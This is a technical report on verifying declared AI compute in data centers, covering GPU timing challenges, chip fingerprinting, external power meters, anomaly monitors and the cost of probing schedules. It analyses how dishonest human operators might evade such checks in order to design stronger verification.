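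Generating the data is also slow, because most of the hashes are intermediate steps that the machine doesn't keep. Amodo Design estimates that a compute tray from NVIDIA's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its disks and could take over 24 hours with them. The tray can't do useful work during this time, but it doesn't have to give up memory between tests.

### When another GPU answers

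None of the four probes shows which GPU answered. An operator can forward a challenge to an identical GPU elsewhere and return its answer. Forwarding takes very little time compared with the seconds it takes to solve a hash puzzle. For the memory test, 350 milliseconds is enough to send the challenge to another continent and receive a short digest.

Monfared and colleagues partly address this with a fingerprint based on rounding errors. Different GPU models add numbers in different orders, so the same calculation gives slightly different results. The method uses the fingerprint as a key to scramble the block before hashing. This can detect an answer from a different GPU model, but not one from another GPU of the same model. They consider this acceptable for their purposes, but a treaty verifier might not.

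The memory test offers some protection against a spare GPU answering for others if the verifier gives each GPU a different block. A spare H100 has room for only one 60-gigabyte block, so it can stand in for only one other GPU. To answer for 1,000 declared GPUs, the operator would need 60 terabytes of fast memory. The hash, squaring and matrix probes lack this protection, so the verifier would still have to run them on all the GPUs at once.

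A unique fingerprint for each chip would help more. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a test in which threads on different parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it depends partly on tiny manufacturing differences. Someone with a trusted copy of the test records each chip's results before the chip is sold, and the verifier later repeats the test and compares the results.

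An operator could save a single recorded fingerprint and replay it, so Tee and Happel use a secret seed to choose which threads race and how long each one waits. They tested 24 H200s with two seeds and ten runs for each, and each run took about 2.9 seconds. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs identified it every time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

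This is promising, but 24 chips are few compared with a data center, and the researchers still have to test whether the fingerprints survive changes in temperature, transport and restarts. They also haven't shown that an operator can't predict a chip's responses, and machine learning could eventually predict those of the room of movable mirrors. Their program may not be the fastest possible, either. An operator with a faster one could use the time saved to forward the challenge to a GPU farther away than the verifier thinks.

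In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measure how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. The resulting map typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles during six hours at full load. It can also reveal the type of chip. For example, on a B200, which consists of two joined dies, reading memory across the join took 30 cycles longer.

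Alpay and Alpay argue that a substitute GPU couldn't reproduce the map, but their own tests compare different products. They rely on earlier work for evidence that chips of the same model differ. The map is also meant to stay the same, so an operator who controls the host might record and replay it. The seeds in the racing test are meant to prevent this.

### Checking the code that runs on a GPU

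Older research used timing to check whether a machine was running the right program. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes how the early systems SWATT and Pioneer did this for ordinary processors. The program reads its own code in a random order and computes a checksum, a number that depends on everything it has read. Malicious code can hide its changes by redirecting some reads to a clean copy, but this takes extra time.

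*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) adapted this method to NVIDIA's A100. The verifier runs in SGX, a protected area of an Intel processor in the same machine. It sends a fresh challenge to every part of the GPU, and the GPU computes a checksum over the verification program. The checksum uses all the GPU's processing units and registers, so other work on the GPU should slow it down. If the answer is correct and arrives in time, the verifier and the GPU set up a secret key, and the GPU checks and runs the user's program.

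Timing can be precise enough to detect a single added instruction. Without tampering, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 0.4964 seconds, for a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 percent. When they added one no-op instruction to the 428 in the loop, even the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, which exceeded the limit.

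But this version lacked self-modifying code, which keeps changing its own instructions so that an attacker can't run an altered copy of the program. Adding it either left part of the GPU unused or made checking very slow, because the verifier has to repeat the whole calculation on an ordinary processor.

| Version of the checksum | Time on the GPU | Share of peak speed | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
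| Without self-modifying code | 0.49 s | 99% | 22–102 s |
| With self-modifying code | 0.13 s | 75% | 10–47 s |
| With self-modifying code and an added inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 8–39 min |

The range in the last column comes from two different processors. Freivalds' check avoids this problem because checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it, but a matrix product doesn't show which program the GPU will run next.

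The method also depends on the verifier being next to the GPU. The time limit of 0.4964 seconds is 2.3 milliseconds above the average, and a message can cross a data center in microseconds, so a faster GPU in another server could answer in time. Ivanov and colleagues propose shortening the calculation until the time limit is tighter than the network delay. They also trust the GPU's hardware and assume that nobody physically attacks the chip. This is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about malicious software, but less so for a verifier checking a government's own data center. SGX is also a weak point because researchers have repeatedly broken it.

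*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares a GPU program's behavior with a trusted recording of the same program. It too defends against an outside attacker, and relies on performance counters that a hostile operator might falsify.

### What a timely answer says about telemetry

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, object that challenge-response probes run on the operator's own untrusted hardware. This is a bigger problem for the telemetry than for the answer. The verifier can check a matrix product and time its arrival without trusting the GPU, but the operator can still send previously recorded telemetry with a correct answer.

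The probes can still expose some replays if the verifier compares the response times with the telemetry. If the telemetry shows an idle GPU but 20 hash puzzles take twice as long as they should, the GPU may be doing hidden work, though heat or a power limit may also have slowed it down. A quick answer from a supposedly busy GPU is also a mismatch, but the operator can easily avoid it by delaying the answer. The operator can't make a slow GPU answer early, so the comparison is useful mainly against recordings that make the GPU look less busy than it is. Even then, the operator can defeat it by pausing the hidden work during each challenge or by using a spare GPU.

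The memory test limits hidden work even when the telemetry is false. If an H100 holds the whole 60-gigabyte block, everything else on it must fit in the remaining 20 gigabytes. This would rule out many jobs on a single GPU, but a large training run can split what it stores across many GPUs, and 1,000 of them would have 20 terabytes left in total. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the model and the data used to update it, so even a trillion-parameter model could fit if the declared work and temporary results took up little space.

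## Test workloads checked with an external power meter

An operator who answers a timed puzzle correctly can still send old telemetry with the answer. A power meter owned by the verifier limits this by recording the electricity the chips use, although the operator still controls what the chips do. Experiments so far have tested whether such a meter reveals hidden work. None included an operator who replays telemetry, but several of their results also apply to replay.

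### What a power meter picks up

The most detailed signal comes from the cable that feeds a single GPU. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply cable of an H200. The coil picks up the magnetic field of a changing current without touching the wire. It responds only to changes faster than about 34 cycles per second, so it measures the current's fluctuations but not its average level.

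The test used 930 five-second recordings of the GPU training or running 17 language models, doing other computations or sitting idle. A classifier distinguished training, inference and everything else with 97 percent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. Each training step ends with the GPU writing the updated model back to memory. The processor mostly waits during this write, so the current dips, which does not happen during inference. The coil took 10 million readings per second, but a much slower meter would work, because almost all of the signal lay below 20 kHz. At 38,000 readings per second, the accuracy was still about 95 percent.

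Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, testing each on a detector fitted to data from the other three. Three of the disguises were detected at least 99 percent of the time, and the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule specifically for detecting the dip raised the fourth's detection rate to at least 98 percent. In the examples they report, the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

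Putting a coil on every GPU in a large data center would take a lot of equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter for a whole facility. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs compute together and then exchange results together, about once a second. Their power drops by roughly 30 percent during each exchange, a shared rhythm that inference doesn't have.

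The rhythm drifts, because every step waits for the slowest GPU. To follow it, the detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in each frame. It then looks for the best path through the frames:

$$V = \frac{1}{N_t}\,\max_{k_1,\dots,k_{N_t}}\left[\sum_j L_{k_j,\,j} - \sum_j |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right].$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of frames, $k_j$ is the frequency step that the path occupies in frame $j$, and $L_{k,j}$ is the logarithm of that frequency's strength relative to the frame's median. Each move to a neighboring frequency, 0.0625 Hz away, subtracts one point from the path's score. A slowly drifting rhythm scores well because the path can follow it with few moves, while a path through noise loses points because it has to jump constantly to stay on strong frequencies.

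At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, this test detected at least 96 percent of five-minute stretches of undisguised training, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. Moderate drift cut the detection rate of a test that assumed a fixed frequency from 98 percent to 23 percent.

The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cancels a one-second rhythm, because every reading then includes one whole high phase and one whole low phase. Detection fell to 32 percent with full-second averaging. Two readings per second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out faster changes first. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings per second. The smart plug that Rahman and Tajdari used to check a GPU's reported power took one reading per second, so it would be too slow.

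Of the eight kinds of disguise in the simulation, only an extremely irregular training schedule hid much. The most effective version hid 73 percent of five-minute stretches. A test that accumulated evidence over a day still caught 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run. The test compares each stretch's score with those of 5,000 simulated stretches that contain no large training run. If a fraction $p$ of those score at least as high, it multiplies a running total by $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, and it raises an alarm when the total exceeds 1,000. A stretch in the top 1 percent multiplies the total by at least 5, so five in a row are enough. With this disguise, a small test model also needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same quality.

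These results depend on a model of data center power that Kimpson and colleagues couldn't check against a real facility. The detector looks for a rhythm in the power draw, so loads other than training would also trigger it if they had a similar cycle. A large enough energy store between the GPUs and the meter could smooth out the rhythm. The verifier would then need a meter on the GPU side of the store, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm.

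### Ordering a workload and looking for it

A verifier who chooses the workload knows what power readings to expect and when. *PowerAlert* uses this to check an ordinary computer for tampering. A small external device sends the computer a newly generated program at a random time and measures the current in the processor's supply line while the program runs. On the test machine, the processor drew 0.87 amperes when idle, 2.34 while loading the program, 1.58 while running it and 1.36 while using the network. The device checks that the program's answer is correct and that these current levels appear in the right order and last the right length of time.

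The power meter times the workload from the current the computer draws, so it doesn't have to trust the computer's clock or allow for network delays. Its model predicted the running time to within about 5 microseconds on average. If an attacker redirects reads to a clean copy, the running phase takes longer, and if the attacker forwards the program to another computer, the network phase takes longer. The design assumes that the attacker controls all the software but has not changed the hardware.

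For a GPU, the verifier could send a random seed that determines a sequence of heavy and light matrix multiplications, such as three seconds of heavy work, five of light and two of heavy. The verifier then receives the results of the multiplications, the meter's power record and the GPU's own power telemetry. If the results are correct, the verifier can compare the two power records.

| Pattern on the meter | Pattern in the telemetry | Likely explanation |
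|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Chips behind the meter did the work, and the telemetry is live or the operator has adjusted it |
| Yes | No | The telemetry is old or invented |
| No | Yes | Chips on another circuit did the work |
| No | No | Chips on another circuit did the work, and the telemetry comes from the declared chips or from a recording |

On Rahman and Tajdari's desktop computer, if the verifier orders a workload that raises the GPU's power from 200 to 500 watts, the power at the wall should rise by about 290 watts, far more than the usual error of 38 watts. A single reading would be enough to detect an unedited recording that stays at 200 watts. On a facility meter, one GPU's change would be too small to detect among thousands, so the verifier would have to order the same pattern on many GPUs at once. If a thousand GPUs each change by 100 watts, the total shifts by 100 kilowatts.

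An operator who sees the order can still add the expected rise to the recording, but must also produce that rise on the meter.

The verifier also has to know what the pattern should look like. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests running the workload on similar hardware that the verifier trusts, but warns that this hardware could contain a backdoor. The alternative is to record the workload on the operator's own chips, but those chips might be doing other work during the recording.

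### Reference recordings of declared work

Scher and Thiergart proposed comparing everything the chips do between tests with a baseline, which recordings on the operator's chips can also provide. If an agreement requires the operator to declare all work, the verifier can treat any departure from the baseline as suspicious without guessing what hidden training would look like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, by Kimpson, tests this check on one H200.

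Kimpson clamped a coil to the GPU's supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text. Other recordings covered ordinary non-AI computation and training, which was either undisguised or disguised in one of five ways. All the AI work used one small model with 168 million parameters.

The monitor summarizes each five-second stretch of current with 25 numbers that don't depend on the current's overall strength. It scores these with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recorded stretches at random values. A stretch unlike the others ends up alone after a few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson built the forest only from declared work and set the alarm threshold so that 95 percent of stretches in separate recordings of declared work scored below it. The monitor raises an alarm when three of five successive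 stretches score above the threshold.

On the test day, training alternated with declared inference in 188 complete episodes that lasted from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds, although 47 of them began while an earlier alarm was still on. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time. It generated text for less than half an hour, so the false-alarm rate during inference could be as high as about six an hour.

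Scores for declared work (0.39 to 0.68) also overlapped with scores for everything else (0.66 to 0.71). The monitor was in alarm almost all the time during undeclared non-AI computation too, so an alarm means only that the work doesn't match the declaration.

The check depends on one set of reference recordings to build the forest and another to set the threshold. Kimpson damaged each set in turn.

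| Fault in the reference | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 188 of 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Idling and prompt reading missing from both sets | 164 of 188 episodes began with the alarm already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Prompt reading missing from both sets, idling only in the threshold set | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold set | Hardest disguised run missed completely | No extra alarms |
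| Training makes up 7% of the forest's set | One common type of training missed completely | No extra alarms |

The verifier would notice the fault in the second row because it causes constant alarms, but the faults in the last three rows give no such warning. When idling was only in the threshold set, the forest had not been trained on it and gave it very high scores. This raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of all the hidden training.

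A dishonest operator needs little time to cause a silent failure. The threshold set had 340 stretches, or about 28 minutes of current readings. Adding 18 stretches of training, or 90 seconds, was enough to hide the hardest run. The threshold is set so that 95 percent of the scores in the set are below it, so once training makes up 5 percent of the set, the threshold falls among the training scores.

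The verifier therefore has to control what runs during the recording. *PowerAlert* removes the computer's storage and installs a clean operating system before learning the normal current. With the brief code access in Scher and Thiergart's proposal, the verifier would know what each recording contains. The verifier also needs recordings from more than one session. In a separate check by Kimpson, a reference made from four minutes of text generation flagged 29 percent of the text generation on other days.

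Kimpson's operator did not adapt the disguises to the monitor. A real data center would also have far more declared workloads, and the reference would have to include all of them. A longer list of permitted patterns may make it easier for a disguised workload to resemble one of them.

### Positive controls

A monitor that has silently failed looks like a working monitor at an honest site, because neither raises alarms. To tell them apart, the verifier can run a positive control by staging a known event and checking that the monitor reacts. Chemists do the same when they run a test on a sample known to contain the substance the test should detect.

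Kimpson gave both monitors recordings of open training. The working monitor flagged 100 percent of the segments of the recordings, while the one that idling had made ineffective flagged 0.17 percent, so a single control run would have exposed the failure.

But the same control would not have revealed the other kind of damage to the threshold. With 90 seconds of training in the threshold set, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6 percent of open training but missed every stretch of the hardest disguised run. In that run, training shared the GPU with declared inference, so its current looked more like declared work and its scores lay closer to the threshold. A small increase in the threshold was enough to hide the run but barely affected the detection of open training. The control therefore has to be as hard to tell from declared work as the hidden work the verifier wants to catch, so a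 verifier concerned about training mixed into inference should use the same kind of mix as the control.

A test workload can also be used to check whether the monitor raises an alarm when the verifier orders the mixture at a time of its own choosing. An operator who knows that the monitor misses subtle mixtures could run a more conspicuous one than the verifier ordered, so that the control succeeds. To prevent this, the verifier should check the results and the running time, as with any other challenge.

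### Computation that a power record can't rule out

Detecting particular disguises doesn't show how much a more inventive operator could hide. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues derive a limit on hidden computation from the total energy alone. They assume that the meter is perfect, that the operator can't alter it, and that the declared work really ran.

Suppose the operator declares $C_{\text{dec}}$ operations and secretly runs $C_{\text{cov}}$ more. The energy over the period is

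$$E = r_{\text{dec}}\,C_{\text{dec}} + r_{\text{cov}}\,C_{\text{cov}} + E_0 ,$$

where $r_{\text{dec}}$ and $r_{\text{cov}}$ are the average energies per operation and $E_0$ is the overhead, the energy that the machine uses even when it isn't computing. The verifier knows $E$ and $C_{\text{dec}}$ but not the rest. The energy per operation depends on the data, among other things, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers.

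If honest work can cost anything from $r_{\text{lo}}$ to $r_{\text{hi}}$ per operation, the verifier has to accept any total up to $r_{\text{hi}}C_{\text{dec}}$ plus the highest plausible overhead. An operator whose declared work actually costs $r_{\text{lo}}$, with the lowest overhead, can spend the difference on hidden work:

$$C_{\text{cov}} \le \frac{(r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}})\,C_{\text{dec}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{cov}}} ,$$

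where $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty in the overhead. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Let $C_{\max}$ be the number of operations the machine could do in the period, $h$ the share of this capacity that the declared work uses, and $\gamma$ the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. As a share of capacity, the hidden work is then at most

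$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov}}} + \frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{cov}}\,C_{\max}},\;\; (1-h)\,\gamma\,\right].$$

More declared work provides more cover but leaves less time. The worst case for the verifier is where the two limits meet.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on NVIDIA's A100, which can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Each operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the GPU multiplied. The overhead was uncertain by 41 watts, because a cold GPU drew about 63 watts, one that had just finished heavy work drew up to 96, and the researchers allowed 5 percent for measurement error. The hidden operations that used the least energy were 8-bit, at 0.51 picojoules each. The A100 can do these twice as fast as 16-bit operations, so $\gamma = 2$.

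The worst case occurs when declared work uses 42 percent of capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second. Honest work at this rate could draw from 144 to 287 watts. The difference of 143 watts, plus 41 watts of uncertain overhead, leaves 184 watts for hidden work. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that is enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations per second, or 1.16 times the machine's 16-bit capacity. The hidden operations just fit into the free 58 percent of the time because they run at twice the 16-bit rate.

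A real operator may not be able to reach all the favorable extremes at once. To test how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran honest and cheating jobs that used almost the same total energy. The most successful cheating run hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity. With these settings, the true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. It could be higher if the operator also changes the clock speed, which barely varied in the experiment.

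This bound is consistent with the 188 successful detections because Kimpson's monitor examined rapid fluctuations in the current and was tested against a fixed set of disguises, whereas the bound uses only the total energy and assumes the operator can choose any schedule. A verifier who also analyzed the fluctuations could probably rule out much of the hidden work that is consistent with the energy total, but nobody has calculated how much.

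### Re-running declared work

An operator can hide undeclared work mainly because the verifier doesn't know how much energy the declared work should have used. The verifier can measure this by rerunning the declared work. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning part of it in a data center that all parties trust not to leak it. As with the hashed network data, the operator commits to the code and data before learning which jobs the verifier will rerun.

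The second run uses the real data, which removes the uncertainty about which numbers the GPU multiplied and leaves only the difference between the two sets of hardware. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy per operation differed by 2 to 3 percent between A100s of the same model. Allowing 0.05 picojoules for this difference reduces the bound from 1.16 to 0.34. For hardware from different manufacturers, they suggest allowing 0.2 picojoules, which gives a bound of about 0.54.

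Re-running the work helps only if the verifier knows the operating point, which is the clock speed and voltage of the original run. Energy per operation grows with the square of the voltage, so if the voltage can vary by 10 percent in either direction, the energy can differ by a factor of $(1.1/0.9)^2$, or about 1.5. If the verifier doesn't know the operating point, the bound stays at about 1 and re-running the work achieves almost nothing. The data center could lock the clocks, the chips could sign their clock readings, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's radio emissions. According to Kimpson and colleagues, none of these methods is ready for use.

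Two further restrictions concern what the operator might do.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, cumulatively | Hidden work not ruled out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy of the declared work, from re-running it at a known operating point | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a real language model | 0.071 |
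| The GPU was never cold and idle | 0.059 |

The 0.51 picojoules per operation in the original bound came from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. In two tests that ran part of an 8-bit version of a real language model on real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. If hidden work uses at least that much, the same spare energy is enough for at most about a fifth as many operations. This is a reasonable assumption about someone who wants to train or run a model, but the meter can't confirm it, and another kind of useful work may use less energy per operation.

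Re-running remains important even with both assumptions. Without it, the formula gives a bound of about 0.39 instead of 0.059. At 0.059, an operator could hide the equivalent of about 1.8 days of full-speed work in a 30-day month. About 70 percent of that 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead, so a trustworthy direct measurement of the overhead would cut the bound to about 0.03.

These figures are for one A100 at a time, and the laboratory measurements used the GPU's own energy counter. A meter on a real supply line would also count the power used by cooling and lost in power conversion, which would make the overhead less certain. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the bound to a facility, where the operator can also choose how to spread the declared work among the machines.

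### Comparing replayed telemetry with the meter

Replaying telemetry does not change what an external power meter measures. An operator who replays last week's telemetry to hide a training run still has to disguise the run's actual power draw, even if doing so makes the run slower or less efficient.

The telemetry also has to match the meter from moment to moment. Suppose a rack's power varies randomly by about 200 watts, and the reported and metered values normally differ by about 100 watts. Live telemetry would have a correlation of about 0.89 with the meter. If last week's telemetry were replayed instead, the correlation would be near zero, with random variation of typically only about 0.18 over 30 independent readings.

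An operator can get around the moment-to-moment comparison by installing a second meter and calculating the reported GPU power from its live readings. The reported power would then be roughly correct, but the operator could still replay the readings that a power meter can't check directly, such as memory use.

The verifier can test this comparison without the operator's help. As a positive control, it can compare last week's telemetry with today's meter readings and check that the alarm goes off. A harder control uses old telemetry from a period with the same workload and nearly the same average power.

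The meter's readings also need to be signed and timestamped when sent to the verifier. Ordering a workload at a random time provides a second check that the readings are live.

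## Planning a probing schedule and its cost

Suppose a verifier monitors a site with 10,000 server racks, each holding 36 GPUs and drawing about 50 kilowatts, like those in the Meta data center that Ardestani, Piga and colleagues describe in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026). The site then has 360,000 GPUs, and its racks draw about 500 megawatts. If the operator sends false telemetry from 1 percent of the racks, it can hide what 3,600 GPUs are doing.

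### How many racks to probe

Every day the verifier picks 300 racks at random and gives each one a one-minute test workload. Each of the 100 false racks has a 97 percent chance of not being picked. The chance that none of them is picked is about $0.97^{100}$, or just under 5 percent, so the verifier has about a 95 percent chance of probing at least one.

Probing a false rack doesn't always expose it. Let $q$ be the chance that a probe exposes a rack that is still sending false data, and $h$ the chance that the operator turns the rack honest for as long as the probe lasts. If the verifier probes $n$ of $N$ racks and a share $f$ of them are false, the chance of at least one exposure is about

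$$1-\left[1-\frac{n}{N}\,q\,(1-h)\right]^{fN}.$$

| Chance that the probe works ($q$) | Chance that the operator turns honest in time ($h$) | Detection with 300 probes | Probes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 95% | 300 |
| 80% | 0 | 91% | 370 |
| 80% | 50% | 70% | 740 |
| 80% | 90% | 21% | 3,700 |
| Any | 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

The formula optimistically assumes that probes fail independently. An operator who finds a way to beat the probe on one rack can use it on all of them. If there is a 50 percent chance that the operator has such a method, 300 otherwise perfect probes have about a 48 percent chance of success, and adding more probes can never raise that above 50 percent.

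The operator may lose very little time by turning honest for each probe. On average, three probes a day land on false racks. If all 100 racks belong to one hidden training run and the operator can pause it for a minute each time, the run loses 0.2 percent of the day. Reloading the run from a saved copy would take longer. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports an average loading time of 33 minutes on a cluster of 504 GPUs, and three such restarts would take up 7 percent of the day. But *PHOENIX* (2026) describes a way to replace failed machines in a 64-server job that cut recovery from at least 150 seconds to about 30. The verifier therefore can't count on lost time to deter cheating. It needs a deadline too short for the operator to make the switch, and it should draw each rack only moments before the probe.

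The daily figure also depends on how much the operator hides. If only 10 racks are false, 300 perfect probes have a 26 percent chance of finding at least one. With a new random sample each day, the cumulative chance reaches 95 percent after ten days.

### Machine time and false alarms

The 300 probes take 5 of the site's 240,000 rack-hours a day, or 0.002 percent. Probing every rack daily would take 0.07 percent. Filling each rack's memory with random data would take longer. Amodo Design estimated 43 minutes for one server tray, so if all trays worked in parallel, filling 300 racks would use 0.09 percent of the day's rack-hours.

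False alarms are likely to limit the schedule long before machine time does.

| False-alarm rate per probe | False alarms per day | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 5,500 |
| 1% | 3 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 11 |

At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a site with 100 false racks would produce about three real alarms and three false ones a day, assuming the probes always detect a false rack. An honest site would also produce about three false alarms a day. Continuously monitoring every chip would produce far more. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, and at that rate 360,000 GPUs would produce almost a million false alarms a day.

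Broken hardware also sets a minimum false-alarm rate. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a 100,000-GPU job suffers a failure every 18 minutes, which would mean about 290 a day at this site. If each failure disables one rack for an hour, about one probe in 800 will reach a dead rack, or roughly 130 a year. The operator should report broken racks before learning which ones the verifier has picked, so that it can't avoid a probe by claiming the chosen rack is broken.

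### Interrupting synchronized training

The figure of 5 rack-hours assumes that a probe delays only the rack it tests. But most large training runs are synchronous, so at every step all the GPUs wait for the slowest. Suppose one job uses all 10,000 racks, and each probe stops its rack for a minute at a different time of day. The whole job then loses 300 minutes, or 21 percent of the day, which amounts to 50,000 rack-hours instead of 5.

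If the probe pushes the job out of the GPU's memory, the job may have to restart. Salpekar and colleagues measured recovery times of up to 10 minutes with about 100,000 GPUs. At 10 minutes each, 300 separate restarts would take 50 hours, so the job would make no progress.

Probing many racks at once stops the job for much less time. Five batches of 60 racks would stop it for five minutes a day, or 50 minutes if each batch forced a restart. The verifier should vary the number of batches as well as their timing, so the operator never knows when the last one has passed. Batching doesn't change the chance that the day's sample includes a false rack, but it gives the operator fewer separate interruptions to prepare for.

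Probes also disrupt a job less if it is more fault-tolerant. Salpekar and colleagues split training into several copies of the model, each on thousands of GPUs, so that the other copies keep training while one recovers. This cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent. The verifier could probe the racks of one copy together, but the same design would let a hidden run continue on other racks while the operator switched the probed ones to honest work.

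Some probes might not delay a training job, because they could fit into time a rack already spends waiting for slower workers. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, studied 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance and estimated that slow workers made 42.5 percent of them at least 10 percent slower. The usual causes were uneven division of the work and pauses in software, not faulty machines. But the operator knows when a rack will be waiting, so the verifier still needs to send some probes at other times.

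Very short probes are another option. Steps in the largest jobs that Salpekar and colleagues describe take about 20 seconds, so a probe of a tenth of a second would barely lengthen one, and 300 probes a day would delay the job by at most 30 seconds. A tenth of a second is long enough for a matrix multiplication but too short to show up clearly in most telemetry, as the power counters discussed below illustrate.

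### Reserving memory on every rack

A memory challenge that uses a permanently stored block takes up memory even on racks that aren't being tested. The verifier might test only 300 racks a day, but all 10,000 must hold the block because any of them could be tested next. If the block fills 10 percent of each GPU's memory, the site loses as much memory as 1,000 racks contain.

Occasional wipes would probably disrupt an operator's jobs less than a permanent block if those jobs already fill the memory, even counting restarts. If the jobs leave a tenth of the memory free, the permanent block hardly affects them and can catch an operator who moves data in and out between wipes.

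### How large a power signal can be

A probe has to change how much power the site uses to show up on an electricity meter. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that training already can make a site's demand swing by tens of megawatts, mostly at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second, because the processors alternate in step between computing and exchanging results.

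The frequency of a load's swings matters as much as their size. Power grids have natural frequencies, and a load that varies at one of them can build up an oscillation. Regions joined by long transmission lines oscillate at less than one cycle per second, neighboring generators at about 1 to 2.5, and turbine shafts at 7 or more. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida drove an oscillation with swings of about 200 megawatts until its operators disconnected it. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) studies slow training cycles because they could drive such oscillations. Utilities can limit how fast a customer's load changes, how far it swings, and how much of the swing falls in a dangerous frequency range, such as 0.1 to 20 cycles per second.

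A deliberate signal should therefore change about once a minute and move gradually between levels. Sudden increases are a particular problem because, according to NVIDIA, power plants can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to them.

Suppose the verifier raises and lowers the whole site's power by 1 percent, or 5 megawatts. This seems feasible, since Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that allows a 100-megawatt job to vary within a 10-megawatt range. If the site's ordinary load varies by 10 megawatts from minute to minute, the signal is half as large as the noise, as in the earlier example of a single server. A correlation test again needs about 90 readings, which now take an hour and a half to collect.

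But the test would show only that most of the site had responded. If the 100 false racks did not respond to the order, the signal would be 50 kilowatts weaker, and the verifier would need about 600 days to notice this on the site's main meter. Finding false racks requires meters much closer to them. Each distribution panel in the Meta data center can carry up to 197.5 kilowatts, enough for about four of the racks, so the verifier would need roughly 2,500 panel meters.

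With those meters, a probe can be small enough to have a negligible effect on the grid. According to simulations by Ardestani and colleagues, reducing a GPU's power limit from 1,000 to 900 watts slows it by about 7 percent. Doing this to a whole rack for a minute lowers its power by 3.6 kilowatts, which a panel meter could detect if the neighboring racks were fairly steady. If the rack belongs to a synchronous job and slows all of it by 7 percent, 300 separate probes delay the job by about 21 minutes a day, or 1.5 percent. This is much less than the 26 percent for the heated room's watermark, although the probes run for only part of the day on any rack.

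Probes that lower power are safer than probes that raise it. The panels at Meta tolerate a 10 percent overload for 17 minutes but trip within a minute at a 40 percent overload, and the main switchboards above them can trip within a minute at 15 percent. About one switchboard in eight had less than 50 kilowatts of planned spare capacity. Meta's software also reduces GPU power as the load nears the limit of the board supplying them, so a large upward probe could slow other people's jobs and weaken the probe's signal.

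### Trials of changing power on command

Two trials show that data centers can make much larger changes than these when grid operators ask. Emerald AI, which sells software for this purpose, led both trials.

| | Phoenix, 2025 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 256 A100 GPUs | 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in a 130-kilowatt cluster |
| Main reduction | 25% for three hours | 10–40% for two to ten hours |
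| Speed of change | 15-minute ramps | About 30% within 40 seconds, without warning |
| Effect on service | Every job stayed within its agreed slowdown | High-priority jobs kept nearly full speed |

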